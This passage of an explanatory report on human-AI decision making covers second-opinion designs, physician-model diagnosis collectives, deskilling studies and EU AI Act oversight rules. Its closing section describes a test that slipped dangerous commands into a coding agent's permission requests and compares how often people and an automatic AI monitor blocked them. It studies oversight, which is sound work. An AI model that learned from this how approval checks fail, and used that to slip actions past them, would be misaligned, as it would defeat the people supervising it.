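Advised people mostly kept their own answers, right or wrong. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend, and so confirmed the AI's correct answers twice as often as advised people did. That person also confirmed more of its wrong answers, because people often make mistakes on the same cases as an AI. Across all cases, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the tree is more accurate overall only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and in these datasets it was right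 77% of the time.

These rates can replace those for AI advice in the earlier calculation from Shi and colleagues, which combined their committees with Sonnet:

49.8 + 0.47 × 12.7 + 0.71 × 15.5 = 66.8%.

That is 1.5 points above Sonnet alone, whereas the rates for AI advice gave 65.2%, just below Sonnet alone. As before, this is only an illustration. The "person" in the example was a committee of three, so a real tree would need three judgements on every item. A second committee would add three more on the 28% of items where the first committee and Sonnet disagreed.

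The second person's skill matters a great deal. Berger and colleagues divided people in five of the datasets into low, middle and high performers. With a high performer as the second person, low performers did 17 points better in a tree than with AI advice, and high performers did 5.6 points better. With a low performer as the second person, everyone did 1 to 3 points worse than with advice. The large gains are probably overestimates, because the unaided answers used to identify high performers also counted towards the tree's score. Still, a hospital with a few excellent radiologists should have them settle disagreements instead of reading routine scans.

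### Whether the comparison is fair

The tree used about 1.34 people per case on average, while AI advice used one person. Some of the tree's advantage over AI advice could therefore come from using more human judgement. That does not explain its advantage over the three-person vote, which used more people than the tree and did worse.

A fairer test would give the advised person a second opinion too. A second, unaided person could judge only the cases where the advised person had rejected the AI's answer. At the rates in the table, that would be about 24 cases in every 100, compared with 34 disagreements in the tree. If the second person did as well on these cases as on disagreements in general, the final answer would be right in about 22 of the 34 disagreements, against 21 for the tree and 17 or 18 for advice alone. That assumption may not hold, and Berger and colleagues did not test this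 arrangement, but independence from the start may not be what produces the gain.

The sum of *k* and *a*, the earlier test of whether a design improves judgement, is barely higher for the tree (1.18) than for AI advice (1.14). The main difference is that the tree sides with the AI more often, which helps when the AI is usually right. In Berger and colleagues' model of advice-taking, if advised people had accepted wrong advice as often as the tree did, they would have accepted 69% of correct advice, almost the tree's 71%.

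A study of fake hotel reviews, separate from the one described earlier, supports this reading. People alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The tree beat plain AI advice by 6.6 points, its largest gain. But when participants also learned how accurate the AI was, advice beat the tree by 6 points. They presumably followed the AI more, while the second person in the tree was still close to guessing. Berger and colleagues examined 16 conditions in which the AI also gave reasons or other information about itself. The tree did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three, all three on these hotel reviews. An organisation whose staff are near chance should not use the tree.

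Always siding with the AI would have settled 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, the same number as the tree. So, averaged over the ten datasets, the tree was about as accurate as full automation, and it used a third more labour than AI advice. The tree may be worthwhile for a hospital that must involve a person in every decision, but a hospital that could legally and safely automate would need another reason to use it.

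People may judge differently when they know they are breaking ties, and only a live trial can settle whether they do. The second people in these datasets judged an ordinary mix of cases and did not know they were breaking a tie. A radiologist who receives only disputed scans knows that every one is difficult and that a person or the AI has classified it as showing cancer. Mixing in some undisputed scans would hide which ones are disputed, but would require more readings.

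### Groups of physicians and language models

The tree suits questions with two possible answers, but two physicians and an AI asked which disease a patient has can easily give three different answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined ranked lists of diagnoses instead. They used 2,133 written cases, and 40,762 lists from physicians, from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on each other's cases. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and all now several generations old, read the same cases and each gave its five most likely diagnoses.

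The combination works as follows:

1. Software matches each diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same answer.
2. Each diagnosis earns 1 divided by its rank, so a first choice earns 1, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3.
3. The software multiplies these points by a weight for whoever gave the list, and adds up the points for each diagnosis.
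4. The diagnosis with the most points comes first in the group's list.

The weights were calculated from one-fifth of the cases and tested on the other four-fifths. Each contributor started with a weight of 1. After each case a contributor got right, their weight rose by the share of the group that got it wrong, so a correct answer counted more when more of the others were wrong. Most physicians had judged too few cases to get their own weight, so all physicians shared a single weight.

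In an invented case, a physician with weight 1 lists pneumonia first, a model with weight 1.2 lists asthma first, and another model with weight 0.9 lists bronchitis first. All three list pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, second. A first choice gets the contributor's full weight and a second choice gets half, so pulmonary embolism comes first with 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.55 points, ahead of asthma with 1.2. A rule that picked one contributor's top answer could not have chosen it, because nobody ranked it first.

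The mixed groups were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models or all five models together, even though the five models combined outperformed 85% of the physicians. Individual models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place, and a group of five physicians did so 55% to 65% of the time. Physicians and models also seldom gave the same wrong diagnosis, whereas models often did so with each other. Combining physicians' and models' answers therefore tended to add more support to the correct diagnosis than to any single wrong one.

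A group of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally helped a little.

Written cases probably exaggerate these gains, as Zöller and colleagues acknowledge. An editorial board had chosen the cases partly for their teaching value, so ordinary complaints were likely too rare, and perhaps the very hardest cases were too. Someone had also already examined the patient, ordered the tests and written down what seemed relevant, which is much of a physician's work. Measures that counted any correct answer in the top five as a success favoured the models, because they had to name five diagnoses while a physician could stop at one. The study did not measure whether patients would have received better treatment.

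Adding people can also make a strong AI worse. The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business describes a forecasting contest about new ventures. The best human results picked the winner in three out of five comparisons, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in nearly four out of five. Combining human judgements with Gemini's was less accurate than using Gemini's alone. The physicians in the other study would probably also have fewer errors to correct with a current model.

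### Correcting an average of advised forecasts

When the answer is a number, people and the AI can make separate estimates, which are then averaged. Averaging can be more accurate than having one advise the other, even when the AI receives the advice. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), showing two language models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

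Often, though, the forecasters have already seen the AI's number. Suppose ten analysts first forecast sales of 100 units on average, the AI forecasts 140, and each analyst then moves halfway towards it. Their new average is 120, and the AI's forecast has half the weight in it. Adding more analysts would not reduce that weight, since a thousand who also started at an average of 100 and moved halfway would still average 120. More generally, *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) argues that the bias caused by information forecasters share does not shrink as the group grows.

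The previous section described how *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* corrects such an average with the help of the first forecasts. In a simplified version,

corrected forecast = first average + (weight the AI deserves ÷ weight it received) × (advised average − first average).

If the AI is about as informative as one analyst, its forecast should get one-eleventh of the weight, and the corrected forecast is 100 + (0.091 ÷ 0.5) × 20 = 103.6 units. If it is as informative as all ten analysts together, it should get half the weight, and the advised average of 120 is already right. If it is as informative as thirty analysts, it should get three-quarters, and the forecast should rise to 130.

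It is hard to know how much weight to give the AI's forecast. A manager who knew this could skip the advice and average the forecasters' first estimates with the AI's directly, since the simplified formula gives the same answer. The working paper estimates the best combination with a statistical model of the information that the forecasters and the AI each have. An organisation with a record of past forecasts can check its own weights more directly, but it needs to save every forecaster's first estimate, because nobody can reconstruct it after the forecaster has seen the AI's. Where there is no record of accuracy, the method in *Neutral Pivoting* gets more information by also asking each forecaster to predict the average of the others' forecasts.

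### Choosing how many people to pay for

More judges cost more, so the choice depends on how an error compares in cost with a judgement. Dividing the tree's extra labour by its gain over AI advice gives the number of extra judgements it takes to avoid one error. The figures below follow from the results in *Beyond AI advice*:

| Task | Gain over AI advice (points) | Extra judgements per 100 cases | Extra judgements per error avoided |
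|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal rearrest | 5.8 | 38 | 7 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.6 | 49 | 7 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 20 | 9 |
| Skin cancer (larger study) | 3.3 | 33 | 10 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | 25 | 22 |
| Beer reviews | 0.3 | 30 | about 110 |

**One person advised by the AI** is enough when an error matters too little to justify collecting several judgements, as when someone sorts customer reviews. It is also the better choice when staff perform near chance and the AI is far more accurate, provided staff know how accurate it is. It also suits work where the person's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because advised people kept 80% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

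**Two independent judges**, with the second called in only if the first disagrees with the AI, make sense when preventing an error is worth more than ten or twenty extra judgements and the AI is at least as accurate as the average person. If a scan takes a radiologist five minutes to read, ten extra readings take under an hour, which is a small effort compared with the harm of a missed cancer. A clinic that already pays two radiologists to read every scan would save labour by switching to this method, but it should first check that the AI and its radiologists don't miss the same cancers.

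**A larger group** is much more expensive for what it adds. In the image experiment reconstructed in the previous section, a group of ten unaided people was right about 87% of the time, compared with 81% for one advised person. Nine extra judgements per image added six percentage points, or one avoided error for every 150 extra judgements. Few organisations could justify that on every case, but they can on the small share of cases that are hard and where an error would be serious. Adding a good model to the group will usually be a cheaper first step than adding another expert.

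## Preventing loss of skill in people who work with AI

A second radiologist who settles disagreements with an AI is worth paying only if that radiologist can still read a scan unaided. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation tends to erode such skills. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practice, which people no longer get when the system does the work.

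Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft. An operator who has only monitored a plant for years may control it like a beginner, making its output swing around the target instead of moving smoothly to it. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, and the job then requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

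Two of the ironies matter most for AI. One is that the original operators of automated plants had learned by running them manually, but nobody could expect later generations to have the same skills. The other is that the better the automation works, the less often operators have to step in, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and not using it

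Deskilling happens when radiologists who could once read scans well unaided lose that ability. A trainee who has always seen the AI's marks may never acquire it, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". A radiologist may also keep the skill but look less carefully because the AI usually finds the cancer. All three problems are separate from the convergence of judgements described earlier.

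The remedy for poor unaided work depends on its cause. Someone who has lost a skill needs practice, a trainee who never learned it needs teaching, and someone who has stopped looking carefully needs a reason to start again. Comparing people's results on a supervised test with their results on ordinary unaided cases can help distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of care. If a radiologist does well on the test but badly in daily unaided work, more training will probably not help.

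### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One purpose is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

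| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The AI seemed to help when compared with the days it was off, but doctors using it found no more than they had without it a few months earlier (last row).

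The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, but these were too rare for that to be strong evidence. Budzyń and two co-authors called the work hypothesis-generating in a reply to critics.

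Even if the fall was real, doctors with decades of experience seem very unlikely to have lost their skill in three months, during which they did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. It seems more likely that they looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on.

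*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no deskilling in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
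|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided results had changed significantly, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the experienced doctors' rate could still have fallen by about five points. The inexperienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase. They might have improved more without AI, but the study has no comparison group to test this.

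Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. But that can't be the whole explanation, because doctors in a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also worked with and without AI over the same period, and their unaided detection did not decline. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, Okumura's team suggest that the better doctors may even have learned from the AI, but they add that studies of deskilling differ too much for firm conclusions. The colonoscopy studies give reason to monitor unaided performance, but they don't show that AI generally erodes it.

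### Learning a task with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill is stronger, because researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without AI.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a study of nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then took an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had either a plain GPT-4 chatbot or a tutor version that gave hints and withheld the answer.

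In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used, then gave them a quiz on it. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, but the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems.

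| Unaided test | Practised without AI | Practised with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maths exam (Bastani and colleagues) | 32% | 27% with the plain chatbot, 32% with the tutor |
| Quiz on the library (Shen and Tamkin) | 67% | 50% |
| Fractions, first experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 74% | 57% |
| Fractions, second experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 77% | 71% |
| Reading (Liu and colleagues) | 89% | 76% |

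During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. A teacher who saw only these scores would have thought both tools worked very well. Bastani and colleagues report that students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. The plain chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, but its mistakes do not seem to explain most of the harm. Students mainly asked it for solutions instead of working through the problems themselves.

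The programmers with AI learned less and finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic, which makes AI coding tools and where Tamkin works, reports that the gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Those without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, and the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

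The first experiment by Liu and colleagues exaggerates the harm. They excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those in the other group who had solved enough with the AI's help. A test before practice fixed this in the second experiment, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6. People with AI also skipped more of the final problems in all three experiments, although in the second the difference (10% against 7%) was not significant. AI users who said they had asked mainly for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI, while those who said they had asked for answers scored 65%.

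The people without AI had just had more practice, and the people with it may have been less willing to make an effort, especially as their pay did not depend on their answers. Fifteen minutes is too short for them to have forgotten how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so their results do not show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

The evidence is weaker for critical thinking in general. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys in which frequent users of AI did worse or reported less mental effort, but people who dislike mental effort may use AI more to begin with.

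AI can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, maths scores rose by 17% among those who got help written by ChatGPT and by about 2% among those who got none. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes from such experiments that people's later ability to work without AI is either unchanged or lower, depending heavily on how they use it. It adds that nobody has shown that AI is eroding learning at scale. Records of AI use cover millions of people but don't measure learning, which experiments have measured in only a few.

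### Which skills people can afford to lose

Some skills are not worth keeping. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that its doctors may have been shifting their attention to other parts of the job, as people did when calculators and autopilots arrived. A doctor who lets the AI spot polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. The argument is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors did those things any better.

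The gain from AI can also be much larger than the loss from deskilling. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. If an AI adds five points to accuracy and works 99 days out of 100, while unaided accuracy drops by six points, average accuracy still rises by almost 4.9 points, so an organisation that cared only about the average could ignore deskilling.

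An organization can't ignore loss of skill if its staff have to take over from the AI or judge its work. They have to take over only when the work can't wait. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. A screening clinic can postpone its mammograms for two days while someone repairs the AI, but an emergency department can't make a patient with a head injury wait. Not everyone needs the skill, as long as enough people on each shift have it.

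People who are there to catch an AI's errors need to be able to judge its work every day. A radiologist who can no longer recognise a subtle cancer can't notice that the AI has missed one, and so catches fewer of its errors even while it is running normally. People need to be able to check an answer, which may take less skill than producing it. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand the concepts, but left out writing code, partly because programmers can easily look up syntax. A software company could accept its staff forgetting syntax, but it would still need them to recognise when the AI's code is wrong.

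### How well the remedies work

**Regular unaided work** is the oldest remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. None of the studies here compared people who did this with people who didn't, and the Polish doctors' results cast some doubt on it, because they worked without AI on about half of their patients and still found fewer adenomas. Practice probably needs feedback too. Bainbridge observed that working knowledge develops only when people use it and find out whether it worked. Old scans with known outcomes would provide both practice and feedback without giving patients a less accurate reading.

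**Judging before seeing the advice** gives people practice on every case and produces a continuous record of their unaided answers. Its effect on how people use advice is better known than its effect on skill, which none of these studies tested over time. People may also look less carefully if they know that the AI will analyze the case next. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which people detected less when they expected AI support. A falling score on first answers may therefore reflect less effort rather than less skill.

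**Tutors that withhold answers** have the best evidence. In the Turkish school, the tutor avoided nearly all of the harm that the plain chatbot caused, though students learned no more with it than with their books. The tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions, which may explain part of the difference between it and the chatbot. Staff made sure that students didn't open other websites. A company will find this harder with its trainees, because they can get answers from another chatbot in seconds. None of these studies tested such a tutor on experienced professionals with work to finish.

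**Periodic unaided tests** can show that staff are losing skill, but they don't restore it. The Turkish students could not tell how much they had learned, so asking staff whether they feel out of practice is a poor substitute for testing them.

### Setting up an unaided test

The hospital should test staff without the AI before introducing it, and compare later unaided scores with that first result. If the AI is already in use, the first test can only serve as a baseline for later changes, unless a similar department without AI takes it too. Staff will nearly always score lower without the AI than with it, but that gap measures how much the AI helps, not how much skill they have lost.

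Each round needs scans with known outcomes that the radiologists haven't seen, including some that the AI gets wrong. The scans in later rounds must be as difficult as those in the first. A simple way to ensure this is to draw up two sets, give half of the radiologists set A and the other half set B, and swap the sets in the next round. Someone must also make sure that the AI is off. In the first pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway. About 25% did so in the second pilot despite a warning, and screen recordings later solved the problem.

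The number of scans depends on the smallest drop that the hospital wants to detect. If *p*₁ is the share of correct answers in the first round and *p*₂ the share after the drop, each round needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

scans. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. For radiologists who start at 70%:

| Drop in unaided accuracy | Scans needed per round |
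|---|---|
| 70% to 65% | 1,374 |
| 70% to 60% | 354 |
| 70% to 55% | 160 |

Pedersen and colleagues planned for almost the same number, 1,376 colonoscopies per phase, to detect a change from 30% to 35%. If the hospital is mainly worried about missed cancers, the figures refer only to scans that show cancer, because a cancer can't be missed in a healthy patient.

Twelve radiologists who read 30 scans each would provide 360 readings, enough to detect a ten-point drop in the department's overall score. Individual radiologists can't be judged this way, because with 30 scans per round, chance alone can move one person's score by more than 20 points. Budzyń and colleagues had the same difficulty and warned against reading much into individual doctors' results.

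The hospital should choose its threshold before it sees any results. Suppose it acts if the department's score falls by at least five points between two rounds of 360 scans. If skill hasn't changed, it will act needlessly about 7% of the time. It will catch a true ten-point drop about 92% of the time, but a true five-point drop only half the time. The real error rates will be somewhat higher, because radiologists' skills will not all change by the same amount. A false alarm does little harm if the first response is modest, such as a month of practice on old scans with feedback, followed by another test. If scores recover within days, the radiologists had probably stopped using a skill they still had. If scores don't recover, the hospital needs longer retraining, or a plan for AI failures that doesn't rely on these radiologists.

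The hospital also needs a minimum score, below which it no longer relies on someone to take over from the AI or check it, because small drops can add up without any of them reaching five points, and new staff have no earlier score to fall from. For trainees, the hospital can compare results with those of earlier trainees at the same stage, the only one of these comparisons that would reveal a skill they never acquired.

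## Using a person as a safety check on AI

A person needs more than skill to stop an AI from doing harm. An organisation that keeps a person for this purpose wants them to stop a rare bad decision, or take responsibility for it afterwards. Average accuracy is almost no guide to whether they will do either.

### What a working check needs

To work as a check, a person needs information, time, competence, the authority to refuse, and a reason to use it.

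A person checking an AI needs information that lets them test what it reports. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth recalls the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator showed a valve as closed when it was stuck open. He also describes Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 saw alarms reporting an American nuclear attack and correctly judged them false. Good supervisors know that their instruments can be wrong. Hallsworth worries that language models weaken this suspicion because their fluent, carefully qualified answers make them seem to be checking themselves.

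Time is the easiest requirement to measure. Someone who must approve 300 files in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, even without a break. If reading the evidence for one file takes five minutes, most files go unchecked.

Competence includes the ability to do the task unaided, which people can lose, and knowledge of how this particular AI fails.

A person has authority over a decision only if their refusal takes effect. A caseworker who can attach a note to a benefit decision but can't hold it back doesn't have that authority.

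People also need a reason to reject the AI's advice. *AI under supervision* (2024), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, lists legal liability and economic incentives among the influences on the final decision. A loan officer who wrongly overrides the AI has to explain the loss, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI, so the officer may well accept advice that looks doubtful. Hallsworth adds that people who feel they have no control over the outcome lose motivation and a sense of responsibility, so removing their authority also weakens their reason to check the advice.

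A shortage of any one of these limits what the others can achieve. Suppose that in 80% of the cases where the AI is wrong, the file contains evidence of the error. The reviewer has time to find that evidence in half of those cases, and acts on it 90% of the time when they find it. The reviewer then stops 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of the errors. Better incentives could raise this to 40% at most, but enough time to read every file would raise it to 72%.

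More oversight can also tire the overseer. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, in which those who had to do a lot of overseeing reported 12% more mental fatigue. The study doesn't establish that overseeing caused the fatigue, but it supports his suggestion to limit how many AI systems one person supervises. But if the AI rarely fails, the overseer has too little to do and stops paying attention.

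### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or diagnose patients. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

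- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

This covers information, authority and part of competence. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hallsworth's complaint that the Act ignores overseers' skills is therefore too strong. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or directly addresses the loan officer's incentive to accept.

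The provision on automation bias covers only awareness of the bias, and awareness alone does not make people better at judging advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for judging whether oversight is "effective" or whether an overseer recognises automation bias. An organisation can set its own standard by giving overseers cases the AI is known to have got wrong and counting how many they reverse.

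Article 14 also has a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watch list. The organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, so the exception may cover many of the uses with the most serious consequences for the person identified.

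Having two people check matches separately catches more false ones if their errors are unrelated. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, for example, both will confirm only 4%. But if both look at the same blurred photograph beside the software's "98% match", they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to 20%. Requiring both to confirm a match also means rejecting more true ones. If each wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, again independently, the organisation loses 19% of them.

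### When Article 14 applies

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed it in July 2026, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, among other reasons. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the two new starting dates.

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
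|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

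An AI that reads mammograms will usually count as a medical device, so the 2028 date applies. For some buyers, the rule for older systems matters more than the delay. A private lender that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to comply with Article 14.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring oversight can do harm. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement.

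Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They tend to follow wrong advice, override correct advice, and struggle to judge how good an algorithm is. The second objection is that even when the oversight doesn't work, the policy makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look safe, so an agency adopts a system it might otherwise have rejected. When the system does harm, the agency and its supplier can point to the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

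In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax authorities used an AI system to look for fraud, with people overseeing it. The human oversight did not prevent discrimination, and HIIG reports that the authorities wrongly asked more than 20,000 parents to repay significant amounts.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. For example, before buying fraud-detection software, a benefits agency might have to test whether its caseworkers notice when the software wrongly flags someone.

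The evidence in earlier sections supports only part of the first objection. The clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice mostly resisted it when it was wrong, but an official who sees the algorithm's verdict first has no earlier answer to defend. The second objection depends only on agencies rarely testing whether their overseers catch errors. Michigan's fraud system illustrates the danger, because it was often wrong even in cases a person had reviewed.

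His alternative has drawbacks too. Approval takes time, and if the algorithm is better than the officials it would replace, people suffer from the officials' mistakes in the meantime. His alternative also suits public agencies better than private companies, which have no electorate to ask. But a company can still follow the first half of it by refusing to count a human check as a safeguard until someone has tested it.

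### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator can protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

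One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected at high altitude, and the crew, who suddenly had to fly by hand, put the plane into a stall and misread their instruments. The pilots made mistakes, but the airline and manufacturer had created a cockpit in which pilots rarely flew by hand at altitude and then had to do so in an emergency. Blaming the crash only on pilot error leaves that arrangement in place.

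Organisations can use Elish's argument to test any human check. Before naming someone as responsible, they should ask what that person could have noticed in the time available, and what would have happened if the person had refused. If the answer is "nothing", the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the process or set the workload. The Navy's charge against the captain of the *McCain* fails this test.

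### The value of a person who doesn't improve accuracy

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's objections focus on errors, and that people have other reasons to want a human involved. Someone who loses a benefit may want an official to hear their side, explain the decision and take responsibility for it, even if officials are no more accurate than the algorithm. They may also want *contestability*, a real chance to challenge the decision and have it changed. HIIG notes that opaque systems make a challenge difficult, because people who suspect discrimination cannot prove it.

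This reply is sound, but it doesn't justify having a person approve every decision. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and has 500 hours of officials' time. Reviewing every decision would leave three minutes for each, which is too little to hear anyone's side. If 400 people appeal and officials spend those hours only on appeals, each gets 75 minutes, which is clearly better for contestability.

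Some people with a good case don't know they can appeal, and others lose their income while they wait. The agency can reduce both problems by giving reasons with each refusal and continuing payments until it has heard the appeal. A person has to check decisions that can't be undone, such as an operation or a deportation, before they are carried out.

Accountability also requires control. Officials can't explain a refusal if they can't see why the algorithm made it, and they can't correct it if they have no power to reverse it. Green and his critics can therefore agree that the worst arrangement is to have a person sign off on decisions they can't change.

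### Asking people to approve an agent's actions

An AI *agent* carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending messages. If an agent took 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day, a person who had to approve each one would have about 29 seconds per action and no time for other work.

For a long time, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive.

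Anthropic therefore had a research firm test 1,053 paid participants on a coding task. At some point in each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The participants didn't know that the study was about this. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its "auto mode", an automatic check in which another AI model decides whether to block an action. Its published counts fill in the following table:

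| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check stopped 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, six more than the 937 stopped by the automatic check alone, a gain of about 0.6%. People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas the automatic check's rate stayed the same.

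Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers let it run longer without interruption. The participants were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer protecting a company's main database would probably check more carefully. But the gap is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it, so routine approval requests still seem to be a poor safety check.

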